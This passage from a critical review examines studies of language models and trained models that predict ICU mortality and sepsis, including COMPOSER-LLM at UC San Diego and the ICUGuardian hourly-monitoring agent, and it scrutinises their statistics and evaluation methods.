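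Newer models have done better, especially with notes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later updated with models from 2025, tested how well LLMs could predict death in hospital from the notes in MIMIC-IV. DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.976 without any training on the task, compared with 0.915 for GatorTron, the best of the smaller language models trained for it.

That result is so high that the timing of the notes matters. The researchers used notes from the patient's admission, and if these included the last days of a stay, DeepSeek-R1 may sometimes have read that the patient was dying or that doctors had stopped treatment. The score would then measure reading comprehension more than how early the model could have given a warning. The margin of error was also wide, with a standard deviation of more than three percentage points for GatorTron.

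When the models were given measurements instead of notes, conventional models did best if they had many patients to train on. Zhu, Gao and colleagues found that LLMs often beat them when the conventional models had only ten training patients, five with the event and five without. This suggests LLMs could be useful when a new disease appears and hospitals don't yet have enough outcomes to train a model. It is a weaker argument for using them in ordinary intensive care, where large databases already exist.

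Larger language models don't always produce better predictions from doctors' notes. Malhotra, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, used several language models to convert notes on 442 ICU patients into numbers, then fed these into conventional classifiers to predict which patients would develop an abnormal ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, a sign of shock. The best AUROC with the three largest models was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for an older and much simpler way of representing words.

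*ICU Time-Series Prediction Benchmark* compares LLMs with conventional models on a wider range of tests, covering death, sepsis and kidney injury in one Swiss and two US intensive care databases. It ranks the models by their PULSE score. Readers can see results for every prompt or only the best one for each LLM. The best-prompt results overstate how well the LLMs would perform in practice, because a hospital has to pick its prompt before it knows which will work best on its patients.

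### Clinicians and language models on the same 20 cases

*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians and LLMs with a model trained on the clinical measurements, ten-second ECG recordings and outcomes of ICU patients in MIMIC-IV. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four clinicians with ICU experience assessed the same 20 cases, predicting whether each patient would die in hospital, need drugs to raise blood pressure, need a ventilator or develop kidney failure.

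Four clinicians each answered four questions, giving 16 comparisons with the trained model. The clinicians did better than the model in two, about as well in five and worse in nine. Across eight comparisons, the two LLMs did better than the model in one, about as well in two and worse in five. The LLMs didn't receive the ECG recordings that the model and the clinicians had.

The researchers then gave the clinicians and the LLMs the model's predicted probabilities and let them answer again. The clinicians did better than the model in six comparisons and worse in five, and the LLMs did better in three and worse in three. The sum of sensitivity and specificity rose by an average of 12 percentage points for clinicians and 16 for LLMs. Some of the clinicians' improvement may have come from looking at the cases a second time.

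Twenty cases are too few to show whether clinicians or LLMs are better. About 15% of the samples in the full dataset came from patients who died in hospital, so a random 20 would include about three deaths, and getting one more of them right would raise sensitivity by about 33 percentage points. Two of the questions were about treatment, and whether a patient will be on a ventilator tomorrow depends partly on the treating doctors' preferences, which neither a clinician elsewhere nor an LLM can know.

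The result suggests having the trained model supply the probability and the LLM or the clinician consider it together with the rest of the record. The Taiwanese researchers recommend much the same. In San Diego, where researchers also tried asking an LLM directly about sepsis, the hospital's existing sepsis model makes the first assessment.

### Asking the same question again

*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* tested how consistently LLMs assess the same patients, using data from 70 people in intensive care at one centre. Gemini, Llama, GPT-4 and R1 each sorted the patients several times into high, intermediate and low risk of dying in hospital, without being told to use APACHE II. Llama was the least consistent, but its answers varied less when it also received discharge summaries from the patients' earlier stays.

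The models also tended to classify more patients as high-risk than APACHE II did, and fewer of those patients died than APACHE II predicted. The overestimation in Taiwan was therefore not limited to one model or disease. Only Gemini identified a low-risk group, and only with the discharge summaries.

High consistency is less reassuring when a model puts most patients in the same group, because its answers will then rarely change even if they depend little on the patients' data. Using three broad groups can also hide changes that would matter with a numerical threshold. If a patient's estimated risk is 0.72 on one run and 0.88 on the next, the patient is in the high-risk group both times, but an alert set at 0.86 would appear only on the second run. *REACT-LLM*, a 2025 benchmark covering hospital death and sepsis in the ICU, runs each LLM five times and reports the range of its results, which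 is more informative than a single run.

Repeat assessments matter even more for a system that reviews patients every hour, like the agents discussed later. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) proposes measuring how much a patient's predicted risk changes between nearby times, relative to the time elapsed. Large jumps within minutes are unlikely to reflect the patient's condition and could set off repeated alerts. But a model that gave a patient the same risk all week would be perfectly stable by this measure but useless as a warning, so researchers also have to test whether the predicted risk rises when it should.

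### Making the patient sicker

Pias, Afrose and colleagues published such a test in 2025, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. The models they tested were trained on patient outcomes, and the most important ones predicted death in intensive care. None were LLMs. Besides using records of real patients, they created test cases with abnormal measurements and checked whether the predicted risk went up.

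One of the researchers' methods was gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes whichever small change to the inputs would raise the model's output most. This can show which kinds of patient a model rates as high-risk, and a doctor can judge whether those ratings make sense. They also mapped which parts of a neural network became active in response to an abnormal value.

The models failed to recognise about 66% of the injuries that could lead to a patient's death, according to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025). TechTarget reported that they overestimated the risk from moderate injuries, underestimated it from severe ones, and issued no alerts for very slow breathing or low blood sugar. The 66% refers to test cases, so the models would not necessarily miss two-thirds of deteriorating patients in a real ICU.

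A likely explanation is that extreme values are rare in the records and that staff react to them at once. When a nurse finds a dangerously low blood sugar, the patient gets glucose within minutes and usually recovers. A model trained on such records may learn that low blood sugar adds little to the risk of death. That could be correct for patients who are treated promptly. But such a model would fail to flag a patient who needed treatment immediately, because it predicts the risk of death rather than the need for treatment.

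The usual accuracy tests can easily miss this weakness. AUROC is calculated over all patients in a dataset, so if only a few have a very low breathing rate, the model's errors on them hardly affect the result. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) therefore recommends "test patients" as an additional check, and argues that patient data alone can't teach a model all it needs to know about future risk.

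An LLM might do better here, since its training text will have included many descriptions of why low blood sugar is dangerous. A hospital could easily test this by changing one value in a patient's record, asking for the risk of death again, and repeating the process for a range of values and patients. The estimate should rise as the value gets worse, and by more than it varies between identical runs. The Taiwanese study didn't include this test, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's estimate would have risen when one of the patients got worse.

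### Explaining another model's score

Even if an LLM's own percentages are unreliable, it could still explain a trained model's score. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with records from US ICUs in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. Their XGBoost model predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data, with an AUROC of 0.855. They gave the patient's data and the predicted risk to Llama 3.2, a small LLM with three billion parameters, and asked it to explain the prediction.

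To check the explanations, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction for a given patient. They compared the factors in the explanation with the three that most influenced XGBoost's prediction, and divided the number of factors the two lists shared by the total number of different factors on them. Two lists of three with one factor in common would score one in five, or 0.2.

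They also tested a four-step pipeline in which the same LLM interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible causes and wrote the explanation. Fourteen patients had results for both versions.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with XGBoost's top three factors | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Explanation matched the predicted level of risk | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
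| Use of guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Use of the patient's actual values (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The four-step explanations referred to guidelines far more often and scored slightly higher for plausibility, but they matched the factors behind XGBoost's scores even less. The LLM received the score without the SHAP results, so it could only suggest why a patient with such values might be at risk. A doctor who reads that the score is high because of the patient's lactate may order another lactate test, even if age contributed most to XGBoost's score.

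Missing data made this worse. Lactate was absent for 81.5% of the test patients and mean blood pressure for 84.7%, after the researchers removed implausible values. They warn that an LLM may sound more certain than such data justify, and suggest checking its explanation against the factors that drove the score. The study can't show how well a stronger model would do, because it used 14 patients, one small LLM and automatic scoring instead of doctors' judgement. But a stronger model would still have to guess which factors drove the score if it didn't receive the SHAP results.

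The Taiwanese study found a similar mismatch. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 inputs by importance and compared its list with the SHAP results for XGBoost. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the prompt, where 1 would mean identical rankings. ChatGPT put the movement part of the Glasgow Coma Scale near the top, but it was one of the least influential inputs in XGBoost. This doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT was wrong about the medicine, because the parts of the scale tend to worsen together. Eye opening, which was among XGBoost's most influential inputs, may have provided the same information.

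### When a prediction causes the death it predicts

A prediction of death can make the death more likely, whereas a timely warning can prevent the event it predicts. If doctors and relatives believe that a patient will almost certainly die, they may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the prediction counts as correct even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

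Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% risk of death, but only 60 of them would die with full treatment. Because of the prediction, doctors withdraw treatment from 50 of them, and all 50 die, including 20 who would have survived with full treatment. Of the other 50, 30 die despite treatment, so the hospital counts 80 deaths. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 30.

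Recalibration can't correct this, because it relies on the same outcomes. It would lower the predicted risk from 90% to 80%, and the next group of patients would start with an estimate that already includes the 20 avoidable deaths. Training a new model on these records would have the same result. Leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would instead make the disease look less dangerous than it is, because in practice they tend to be the sickest.

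Severe brain haemorrhage is especially prone to this problem because patients are often unconscious and on a ventilator, and somebody has to decide whether to continue treatment. The Taiwanese study counted every death in hospital, and its 18 inputs didn't include decisions to limit treatment. XGBoost's predictions may therefore partly reflect when doctors at those hospitals tended to stop treatment, as well as how ill the patients were. ChatGPT could have picked up a similar bias from medical texts, since published death rates also include patients whose doctors withdrew treatment.

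When a model runs in silent mode, staff can't see its predictions, so the predictions can't influence treatment, although doctors' own pessimism still can. Once staff can see the predictions, the hospital needs to record when they limited treatment, why, and whether they had seen the score. A trial that showed the score for some patients and hid it for others could test whether it led to earlier withdrawal of treatment and more deaths.

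The danger is greatest when a model overestimates a patient's risk of death. In the Taiwanese test, 84 of the 149 patients to whom zero-shot ChatGPT gave a risk of 86% or higher survived their hospital stay. If their doctors had believed those figures and withdrawn treatment, some of the 84 would probably have died, which would have made ChatGPT look better calibrated.

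## A language model as a second check on sepsis alerts in San Diego

At the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), an LLM checks some sepsis alerts before nurses see them. A model called COMPOSER estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and the LLM reads the patient's notes only when that estimate is neither clearly high nor clearly low. UCSD researchers tested COMPOSER on records from ICUs and emergency departments, but all their work with the LLM was in two emergency departments.

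### A model that can decline to answer

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduced COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis and is designed to warn staff four hours ahead. The researchers trained it on UCSD records and also tested it on records from Emory University Hospital, with 515,720 patients in all. COMPOSER uses 40 inputs, including vital signs, blood results, age and length of stay, but not clinical notes.

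COMPOSER's developers tried to keep it from relying on staff's own suspicions, which the Bern model may have done. The network gives older measurements less weight, but it can't directly use how often staff ordered a test.

COMPOSER can also decline to give a risk, using a method called conformal prediction. The developers stored two sets of past examples, one from patients about to develop sepsis and one from other patients. Every hour, the software measures how closely a patient's data resemble the stored examples. It then calculates, for each set:

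p = number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new one ÷ number of stored examples

Suppose the sepsis set holds 1,000 examples and only 30 are at least as unusual as the new patient. Then p is 0.03, below COMPOSER's limit of 0.05, so the patient doesn't fit that set. If the patient doesn't fit the other set either, COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This guards against data-entry errors, long gaps in the record and kinds of patient not represented in the model's training data.

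The developers could also leave out of the stored examples those on which the model had made large errors, such as patients without sepsis who got high scores. New patients who resemble the omitted ones are then more likely to get no score, which hides some of the model's known mistakes. In the ICU records, COMPOSER gave no score for 25% to 28% of the hours that did not precede sepsis and 12% to 14% of those that did.

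In UCSD's ICUs, COMPOSER produced 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.132 for Epic's sepsis model over the same months. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 14 false alarms a day instead of 63. In Emory's ICUs, a plain neural network produced 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER produced 0.043. Yet the reported PPV was almost the same for both, 23.0% and 24.3%. Removing six out of seven false alarms should have raised the PPV much more, so the Emory figures are hard to reconcile.

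Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do when a patient's result is indeterminate. If the screen shows nothing, a nurse may assume the risk is low. They suggest telling staff why COMPOSER gave no answer and, where data are missing, recommending more tests.

### Fewer deaths than expected

UCSD switched on COMPOSER's alerts in its two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. An alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient with a high score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. The first reply silenced the alert for 8 hours and the other two for 12.

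*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the alerts were launched with 1,152 from the five months after. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in over half of the alerts and left about 6% unanswered. In the later group, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference is 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%, or 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

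More than half of that difference comes from a predicted rise in mortality. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch, so it actually fell by only 0.8 points. The statistical model predicted a rise partly because it adjusted for the season, and sepsis is often deadlier in winter. But its estimate of winter's effect came from early 2021 and the winter of 2021–22, when COVID-19 was filling hospitals. The researchers adjusted for patients' own COVID-19 infections, but crowding and staff shortages could have raised mortality among other patients too. If so, the predicted 11.4% was too high.

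Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with little access to other care. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other hospital, a specialist referral centre, may have been too ill with other conditions for earlier treatment to save them. They also point out that staff may have responded well because they knew researchers were watching. As with other before-and-after studies, some other change could explain the fall in deaths.

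The alerts might have helped by increasing the share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, which was 53.4%, against an expected 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, although nurses probably chose that reply for the patients who most clearly had an infection. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

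### How the language model reads the notes

A COMPOSER score of 0.6 originally triggered an alert. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, lowered the threshold to 0.5 to catch more patients and added an LLM to keep down the extra false alerts. (Their team included Karandeep Singh, who had tested Epic's model at Michigan.) The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, handles scores in three ways:

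- Below 0.5, it does nothing.
- Above 0.75, it alerts the nurse without consulting the LLM.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, it alerts the nurse only if the notes support a diagnosis of sepsis.

The LLM was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that UCSD could run inside its own secure system. For each of about 50 signs, such as fever or fluid in the lungs, software picked the five passages in the notes that seemed most relevant. The LLM then answered yes or no to whether the sign was present and gave a short reason. It did this three times, and the system took the majority answer.

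The LLM only finds the evidence, and a separate calculator uses its answers to rank 19 conditions by probability. These are severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can look like it, including heart failure, influenza, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lungs. Under a fixed rule, the system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has answered yes to "suspicion of bacterial infection".

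The calculator uses Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of a condition D when new evidence arrives:

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(signs | D) ÷ P(signs)

P(D) is how common the condition is before anyone looks at the notes, and P(signs | D) is how often patients with the condition have those signs. The calculator gets the second number by multiplying the separate probabilities:

P(signs | D) = P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × P(sign 3 | D) …

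The table gives a worked example for a patient with three signs and only three possible conditions. The probability of each sign in sepsis comes from Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, which tested a simpler version of the system. The other numbers are invented.

| | Sepsis | Influenza | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading the notes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
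| Fever | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Raised inflammatory markers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Suspicion of bacterial infection | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All four multiplied | 0.0675 | 0.0162 | 0.0030 |
| Probability after reading the notes | 78% | 19% | 3% |

To get the last row, the calculator divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.0867.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the signs are independent of each other among patients with the same condition, and often they aren't. Shashikumar and Nemati print Mixtral's answers for a real patient with a white blood cell count of 16.1. The answers list the high count as the reason for saying yes to raised inflammatory markers and also as a reason to suspect a bacterial infection, so the calculator counted one blood test as two pieces of evidence.

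In the example above, suppose that raised markers are equally common in all three conditions once a doctor suspects an infection. The markers then add no information, and the correct probability of sepsis is 68% instead of 78%. This error would not change the alert, because the alert rule uses only the ranking and sepsis would still come first. It could change the alert for a patient in whom sepsis ranks near fifth.

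Some of the published probabilities are also unrealistic. The value for a fast heart rate is 0.05, which would mean that only one in 20 patients with sepsis has one. The researchers used a search procedure to find values that made the system perform well on patients from September 2023. Values chosen this way can help separate patients with sepsis from others, but a doctor shouldn't read the results as real probabilities.

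The LLM's answers can contradict each other too. Mixtral correctly reported that one patient's blood pressure and pulse were normal, but when asked about organ dysfunction, it answered yes and listed low blood pressure and a fast pulse among its reasons. Llama-3, a smaller LLM given the same notes, answered no. Across 1,320 visits, the two models led to almost the same sensitivity and PPV in the simpler version of the system, so such disagreements may partly cancel out. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs were, on average, about as accurate as doctors at extracting signs from admission notes.

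### The results with and without the language model

The main test used records of 1,320 emergency visits from October to December 2023, about 16% of them by patients with sepsis. The researchers also ran the system in silent mode from 1 May 2024 and analysed 754 visits up to 15 June. The simpler version in the table calculates only the likelihood of sepsis and does not rank other conditions.

| | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per patient-hour |
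|---|---|---|---|
| **Past records** | | | |
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Simpler version with LLM | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| LLM asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | not reported |
| **Silent mode** | | | |
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Simpler version with LLM | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

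With 20 such patients under observation all day, false alarms would fall from about 18 to about four. Notes are often unfinished when an alert is due, so in silent mode the LLM had to work with whatever doctors had written so far, but its performance didn't drop.

Sensitivity stayed about the same despite the lower threshold, so the LLM must have filtered out roughly as many true cases as the lower threshold added. The *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* reports that sensitivity fell from 76.7% to 72.8% in the September 2023 data used to develop the system.

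The researchers also tried replacing the list of signs and the calculator by asking the LLM directly whether the patient had sepsis. Scores above 0.75 still triggered an alert automatically, yet the system caught only about a third of cases. This supports using the LLM to find evidence and leaving the decision to a rule, but the comparison was unfair to the LLM in two ways.

The LLM was asked whether the patient had sepsis in the current admission, but the test gave credit for alerts up to 48 hours before sepsis began. An LLM that correctly answered "no" at noon would therefore have been scored as missing a patient who developed sepsis at 4 p.m. The LLM also had far less to read than in the full system, where software selected five passages for each sign instead of five in total. Mixtral is an old model by now, and a newer one might do much better if it were given all the notes and asked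 about the next few hours.

### Two rules for counting alerts

The most serious problem with the PPV of 52.9% is how Shashikumar and colleagues counted alerts. They counted a hit if a patient with sepsis had severe sepsis anywhere in the top five conditions on their list, but counted a false alert only if a patient without sepsis had it in first place. The system alerts the nurse whenever sepsis is in the top five and the LLM finds a suspicion of infection. A patient with influenza whose list had sepsis in third place would therefore set off an alert that the researchers wouldn't have counted as false.

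The published percentages imply about 155 true alerts and 138 false ones among the 1,320 visits. The paper doesn't report how many patients without sepsis had it ranked second to fifth by the LLM. If there were another 138, and they counted as false alerts, the PPV would fall to 36%, close to the simpler version's 31.9%. The LLM would still be useful, but ranking 19 conditions would lose most of its advantage.

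The researchers included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, which affects the sensitivity. Patients who developed sepsis without exceeding that score aren't counted as missed cases, although a nurse would have received no warning about them. If COMPOSER gave 85% of all patients with sepsis a score above 0.5, for example, a sensitivity of 72% among them would mean 61% overall. The selection doesn't affect the PPV, because the excluded patients could never have set off an alert, but it makes the false alarm rate look worse than it would be across a whole department, where most patients have low scores.

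### Infections that doctors already suspected

The researchers argue that many of the false alerts were still useful. Two doctors reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alerts and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert appeared. A third doctor settled disagreements, and all three were co-authors of the study. The abstract reports that these patients had bacterial infections, but the reviewers judged only whether one was suspected.

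*COMPOSER-LLM*, a post by the developers, counts such patients as hits and arrives at an "effective" PPV above 80%. That goes too far, because for scores in the middle range the system alerts only if the LLM has found a suspicion of infection in the notes, and a reviewer who reads the same notes will often find one too. A doctor may also have already written that suspicion in the notes.

This is the label leakage that Kamran and colleagues looked for in Epic's model, except that the LLM can pick up a doctor's written words, such as "possible pneumonia", as well as the orders that follow. *AIVIS*, the abstract of a US government research grant for the developers' work, mentions the criticism that sepsis models are "essentially looking over clinician's shoulders".

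COMPOSER-LLM has some protection against this, because it makes no prediction once a patient has received antibiotics. That removes the most obvious sign of treatment, but the model can still use the doctor's written opinion. The paper also doesn't report how long the alerts came before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, which would show how much the alerts added.

The system often had little time to give a warning, because it made its first prediction two hours after a patient's initial assessment, and the median patient with sepsis in the silent-mode test developed it at 2.3 hours. The LLM also needs at least one note or scan report. A patient with a score of 0.7 but no note or report yet gets no alert, even though COMPOSER alone sends alerts from 0.6. A crowded department where doctors write their notes late could therefore lose warnings when it most needs them.

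An ICU would present different difficulties. Many ICU patients already receive antibiotics, and the tested system would ignore all of them, even those who develop a new infection that the drugs don't treat. Sedation hides confusion, and a ventilator can control the breathing rate. ICU notes also mention infection constantly, often to say that doctors have ruled it out. The LLM would have to distinguish a new suspicion from an old one copied from yesterday's note. A hospital could test the system in its ICU in silent mode, as UCSD did in its emergency departments.

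### What changed when nurses saw the alerts

UCSD replaced COMPOSER with COMPOSER-LLM in both of its emergency departments in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the 20 months before. The share of alerts to which staff replied "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but this difference could be due to chance.

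The fall in dismissals is encouraging, but it partly follows from the system's design. Alerts in the middle range now require a suspicion of infection in the notes, so nurses have less reason to reply that nobody suspects one. Nurses could also give the same reply whether or not an infected patient has sepsis, so their replies can't confirm the PPV from the silent test.

The number of alerts is harder to interpret. The abstract reports 2,539 "alert events" before the change (about 127 a month) and 1,978 after it (about 247 a month). If the researchers counted both periods in the same way, monthly alerts nearly doubled. Staff would then have dismissed a smaller share of alerts but more of them each month, roughly 44 to 54 instead of 32 to 38.

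But the earlier figure doesn't fit the 2024 study. Boussina and colleagues reported an average of 235 alerts a month from December 2022 to April 2023. Those five months would account for about 1,175 of the 2,539 alerts, leaving about 90 a month for the rest of the period. Alerts may have dropped sharply after April 2023, or the abstract's total may include only some of them. The abstract doesn't define an alert event, so the number of alerts could have doubled or hardly changed.

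Staff saw more alerts than the silent test suggested. The test's published percentages imply that COMPOSER-LLM flagged about 170 patients in six and a half weeks, or about 110 a month, compared with 247 alerts a month in live use. Some patients may have set off several alerts, and the live period included a winter, which may also have raised the number. The counting rule could explain part of the gap too. If a patient didn't have sepsis but it ranked second to fifth as a possible diagnosis, the alert would reach nurses in live use, but the silent test didn't count it. Publishing the number of patients with an alert, and how many of them had sepsis, would settle the matter.

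This was another before-and-after comparison, and the abstract doesn't report deaths. The 2024 mortality result came from COMPOSER without an LLM, so it isn't evidence that the LLM saves lives.

### A randomised trial of feedback to doctors

UCSD has also run a randomised trial in which an LLM reviewed doctors' treatment of sepsis after the patient had left, rather than warning them about patients at risk. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether quick feedback would improve compliance with SEP-1, Medicare's measure of sepsis care. SEP-1 is based on whether staff gave antibiotics and fluids and did certain tests in time, and the result affects what Medicare pays the hospital. Checking its 63 steps by hand is slow, so hospitals usually review only a sample of patients.

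The researchers randomly assigned 66 senior emergency doctors to two groups of 33. In one group, an LLM (Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters) assessed every eligible patient's care at discharge. The doctor then received an email that either congratulated them or explained what was missing, and sometimes a phone call from the head of the hospital's sepsis programme. Doctors in the other group heard three or four months later, and only about cases in the usual sample of 20 a month.

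| | Prompt feedback (180 patients) | Usual feedback (121 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Care that met SEP-1 | 82.9% | 70.1% |
| Failed the fluid requirement | 3 (1.7%) | 16 (13.2%) |
| Received the full volume of fluid, where required | 54 of 73 (74.0%) | 38 of 57 (66.7%) |
| Admitted to an ICU | 36 (20.0%) | 25 (20.7%) |
| Died within 30 days | 25 (13.9%) | 13 (10.7%) |

Compliance was 13 percentage points higher with prompt feedback (95% interval 2.5 to 23.4). Most of the improvement was in the fluid requirement, which a doctor can meet by giving 30 millilitres per kilogram or by recording a good reason for giving less, such as heart failure. The share of patients who received the full volume rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance, so much of the improvement may have come from better record-keeping.

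The trial found no effect on deaths. The odds ratio was 1.34, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 2.77, so the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of death to more than a doubling. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference in compliance, and 301 patients were far too few to detect a difference in mortality. Even a larger trial might find no effect, because a recent review cited by Boussina and colleagues found no good evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to survival.

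The groups also ended up unequal in size, and much of the imbalance arose because more doctors remained in the feedback group. After departures, and without the doctors who had no eligible patients, there were 30 doctors in the feedback group and 23 in the usual group, with about six and five patients each. Seven doctors in the usual group had no eligible patients, compared with two in the feedback group, and the paper doesn't explain why. One physician who rated the trial by Boussina and colleagues for McMaster University's KT+ service noted that doctors knew which group they were in, and that this could have influenced which patients they took on.

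Three experienced reviewers also checked every eligible case and made the final decision. They agreed with the LLM in 92% of cases. The trial shows that fast, personal feedback changed how well doctors met or documented the measure. An LLM makes such feedback affordable for every patient, but a team of human reviewers working at the same speed might have had the same effect.

The results have commercial value for Healcisio, a UCSD start-up that *AIVIS* names as a partner in developing the sepsis system. The company, now called Clairyon, advertises SEP-1 reports written by AI with over 90% accuracy. The LLM did the same task in the trial. Clairyon's chief medical officer, Mike McCurdy, appears to be the Michael T. McCurdy listed as an author of the trial. In a June 2026 press release, SEQSTER, a health data company working with Clairyon, described COMPOSER's 17% reduction in sepsis deaths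 as "proven" and set a goal of saving 50,000 more lives. The 17% figure comes from the five-month comparison in which deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

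## Language model agents that review intensive care patients every hour

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, an agent that reviews every patient every hour and looks up the records it needs. No other model has to trigger the review, whereas the LLM in San Diego read a patient's notes only after COMPOSER had produced a borderline score.

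Hourly review is hard for an LLM because it retains nothing from one call to the next. If a patient's blood pressure is low at 2 pm and still low at 3 pm, an LLM given only the current data may alert staff twice about the same problem. It may also miss a slow decline, because a kidney result can look harmless until someone compares it with the previous day's. ICUGuardian therefore keeps a running record of each patient and uses a fixed rule to block repeat alerts.

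### One hourly review

A clinician first tells the system in ordinary language what to watch for. The LLM then writes a monitoring plan from the patient's current data and 12 published guidelines. The plan covers four treatments: drugs to raise blood pressure, a ventilator, continuous kidney replacement and blood products. For each one, it lists the measurements to follow and the conditions that suggest the patient will soon need it. A second call to the LLM checks the plan against the guidelines. The software then locks the plan, so the agent can't change its goals during the stay.

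Every hour, the system goes through four steps:

1. Ordinary software compiles a snapshot with the latest vital signs, blood results from the past 24 hours, current drugs and procedures, and fluid balance.
2. The LLM updates the running record with trends, organ scores and the treatments under way. It can call small programs, known as tools, to fetch older data or calculate a score such as SOFA.
3. A separate call to the LLM compares the updated record with the plan and recent alerts. It proposes any new alerts and gives a reason for each.
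4. The fixed rule decides which of the proposed alerts to send.

The rule blocks a warning about a treatment the patient is already receiving. It also blocks an alert about a problem staff have already been told about, unless new measurements show that the patient has got worse. If the problem resolves and then returns, the alert goes through. The rule therefore depends on the patient's condition, unlike the eight-hour muting that hid timely sepsis alerts in Boston, which was based only on elapsed time.

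In one replayed stay, a mean blood pressure of 64 mmHg set off an alert. The pressure rose to 67 and then fell to 60. The patient was no longer receiving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. ICUGuardian sent a new alert that the patient might need the drug again, 79 minutes before staff restarted it.

The running record stores the patient's data and the agent's own alerts in separate files. Otherwise, a mistaken alert at 2 pm could look like evidence at 3 pm that the patient had the problem.

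### The replay test

Yang and colleagues replayed the records of 100 adult ICU stays, 50 from MIMIC-IV and 50 from two other US databases. A simulated clock moved forward an hour at a time, and the agent could see only records from before the simulated time. Each replay covered three to four days, for a total of 317.5 patient-days and 7,742 hourly reviews.

The researchers left out clinical notes to keep hindsight out of the test. As in the Taiwanese study of ChatGPT, the LLM therefore couldn't use its ability to read free text.

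They checked the alerts against 442 events of three kinds:

- 61 were new starts of one of the four treatments. An alert counted if it came after the first sign that the patient needed the treatment and before staff started it.
- 175 were cases of organ dysfunction, such as a rise of two points in SOFA, new sepsis or worsening kidney injury. These came only from the MIMIC-IV stays.
- 206 were single measurements beyond a limit, such as an oxygen saturation below 88% or a potassium level above 6.

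For organ dysfunction and single measurements, an alert counted as correct if it came within two hours before or after the event, so an alert an hour after a patient's oxygen level fell was a success. These results show how well the agent notices deterioration, but only the treatment results show whether it can anticipate events.

The main comparison was with the same LLM, Qwen3.5, working alone. It received the same snapshot and guideline advice and most of the same tools, and could save notes for itself. The researchers also tested four other LLMs, fixed rules, and models trained on the outcomes of 14,785 other MIMIC-IV stays. The table includes the most informative comparisons. LightGBM is a decision-tree method like the one used in Bern.

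| Method | Treatments anticipated | Alerts | Organ dysfunction found | Alerts | Single measurements found | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICUGuardian | 78.7% | 271 | 71.4% | 319 | 97.6% | 234 |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 41.0% | 876 | 13.1% | 227 | 78.2% | 1,177 |
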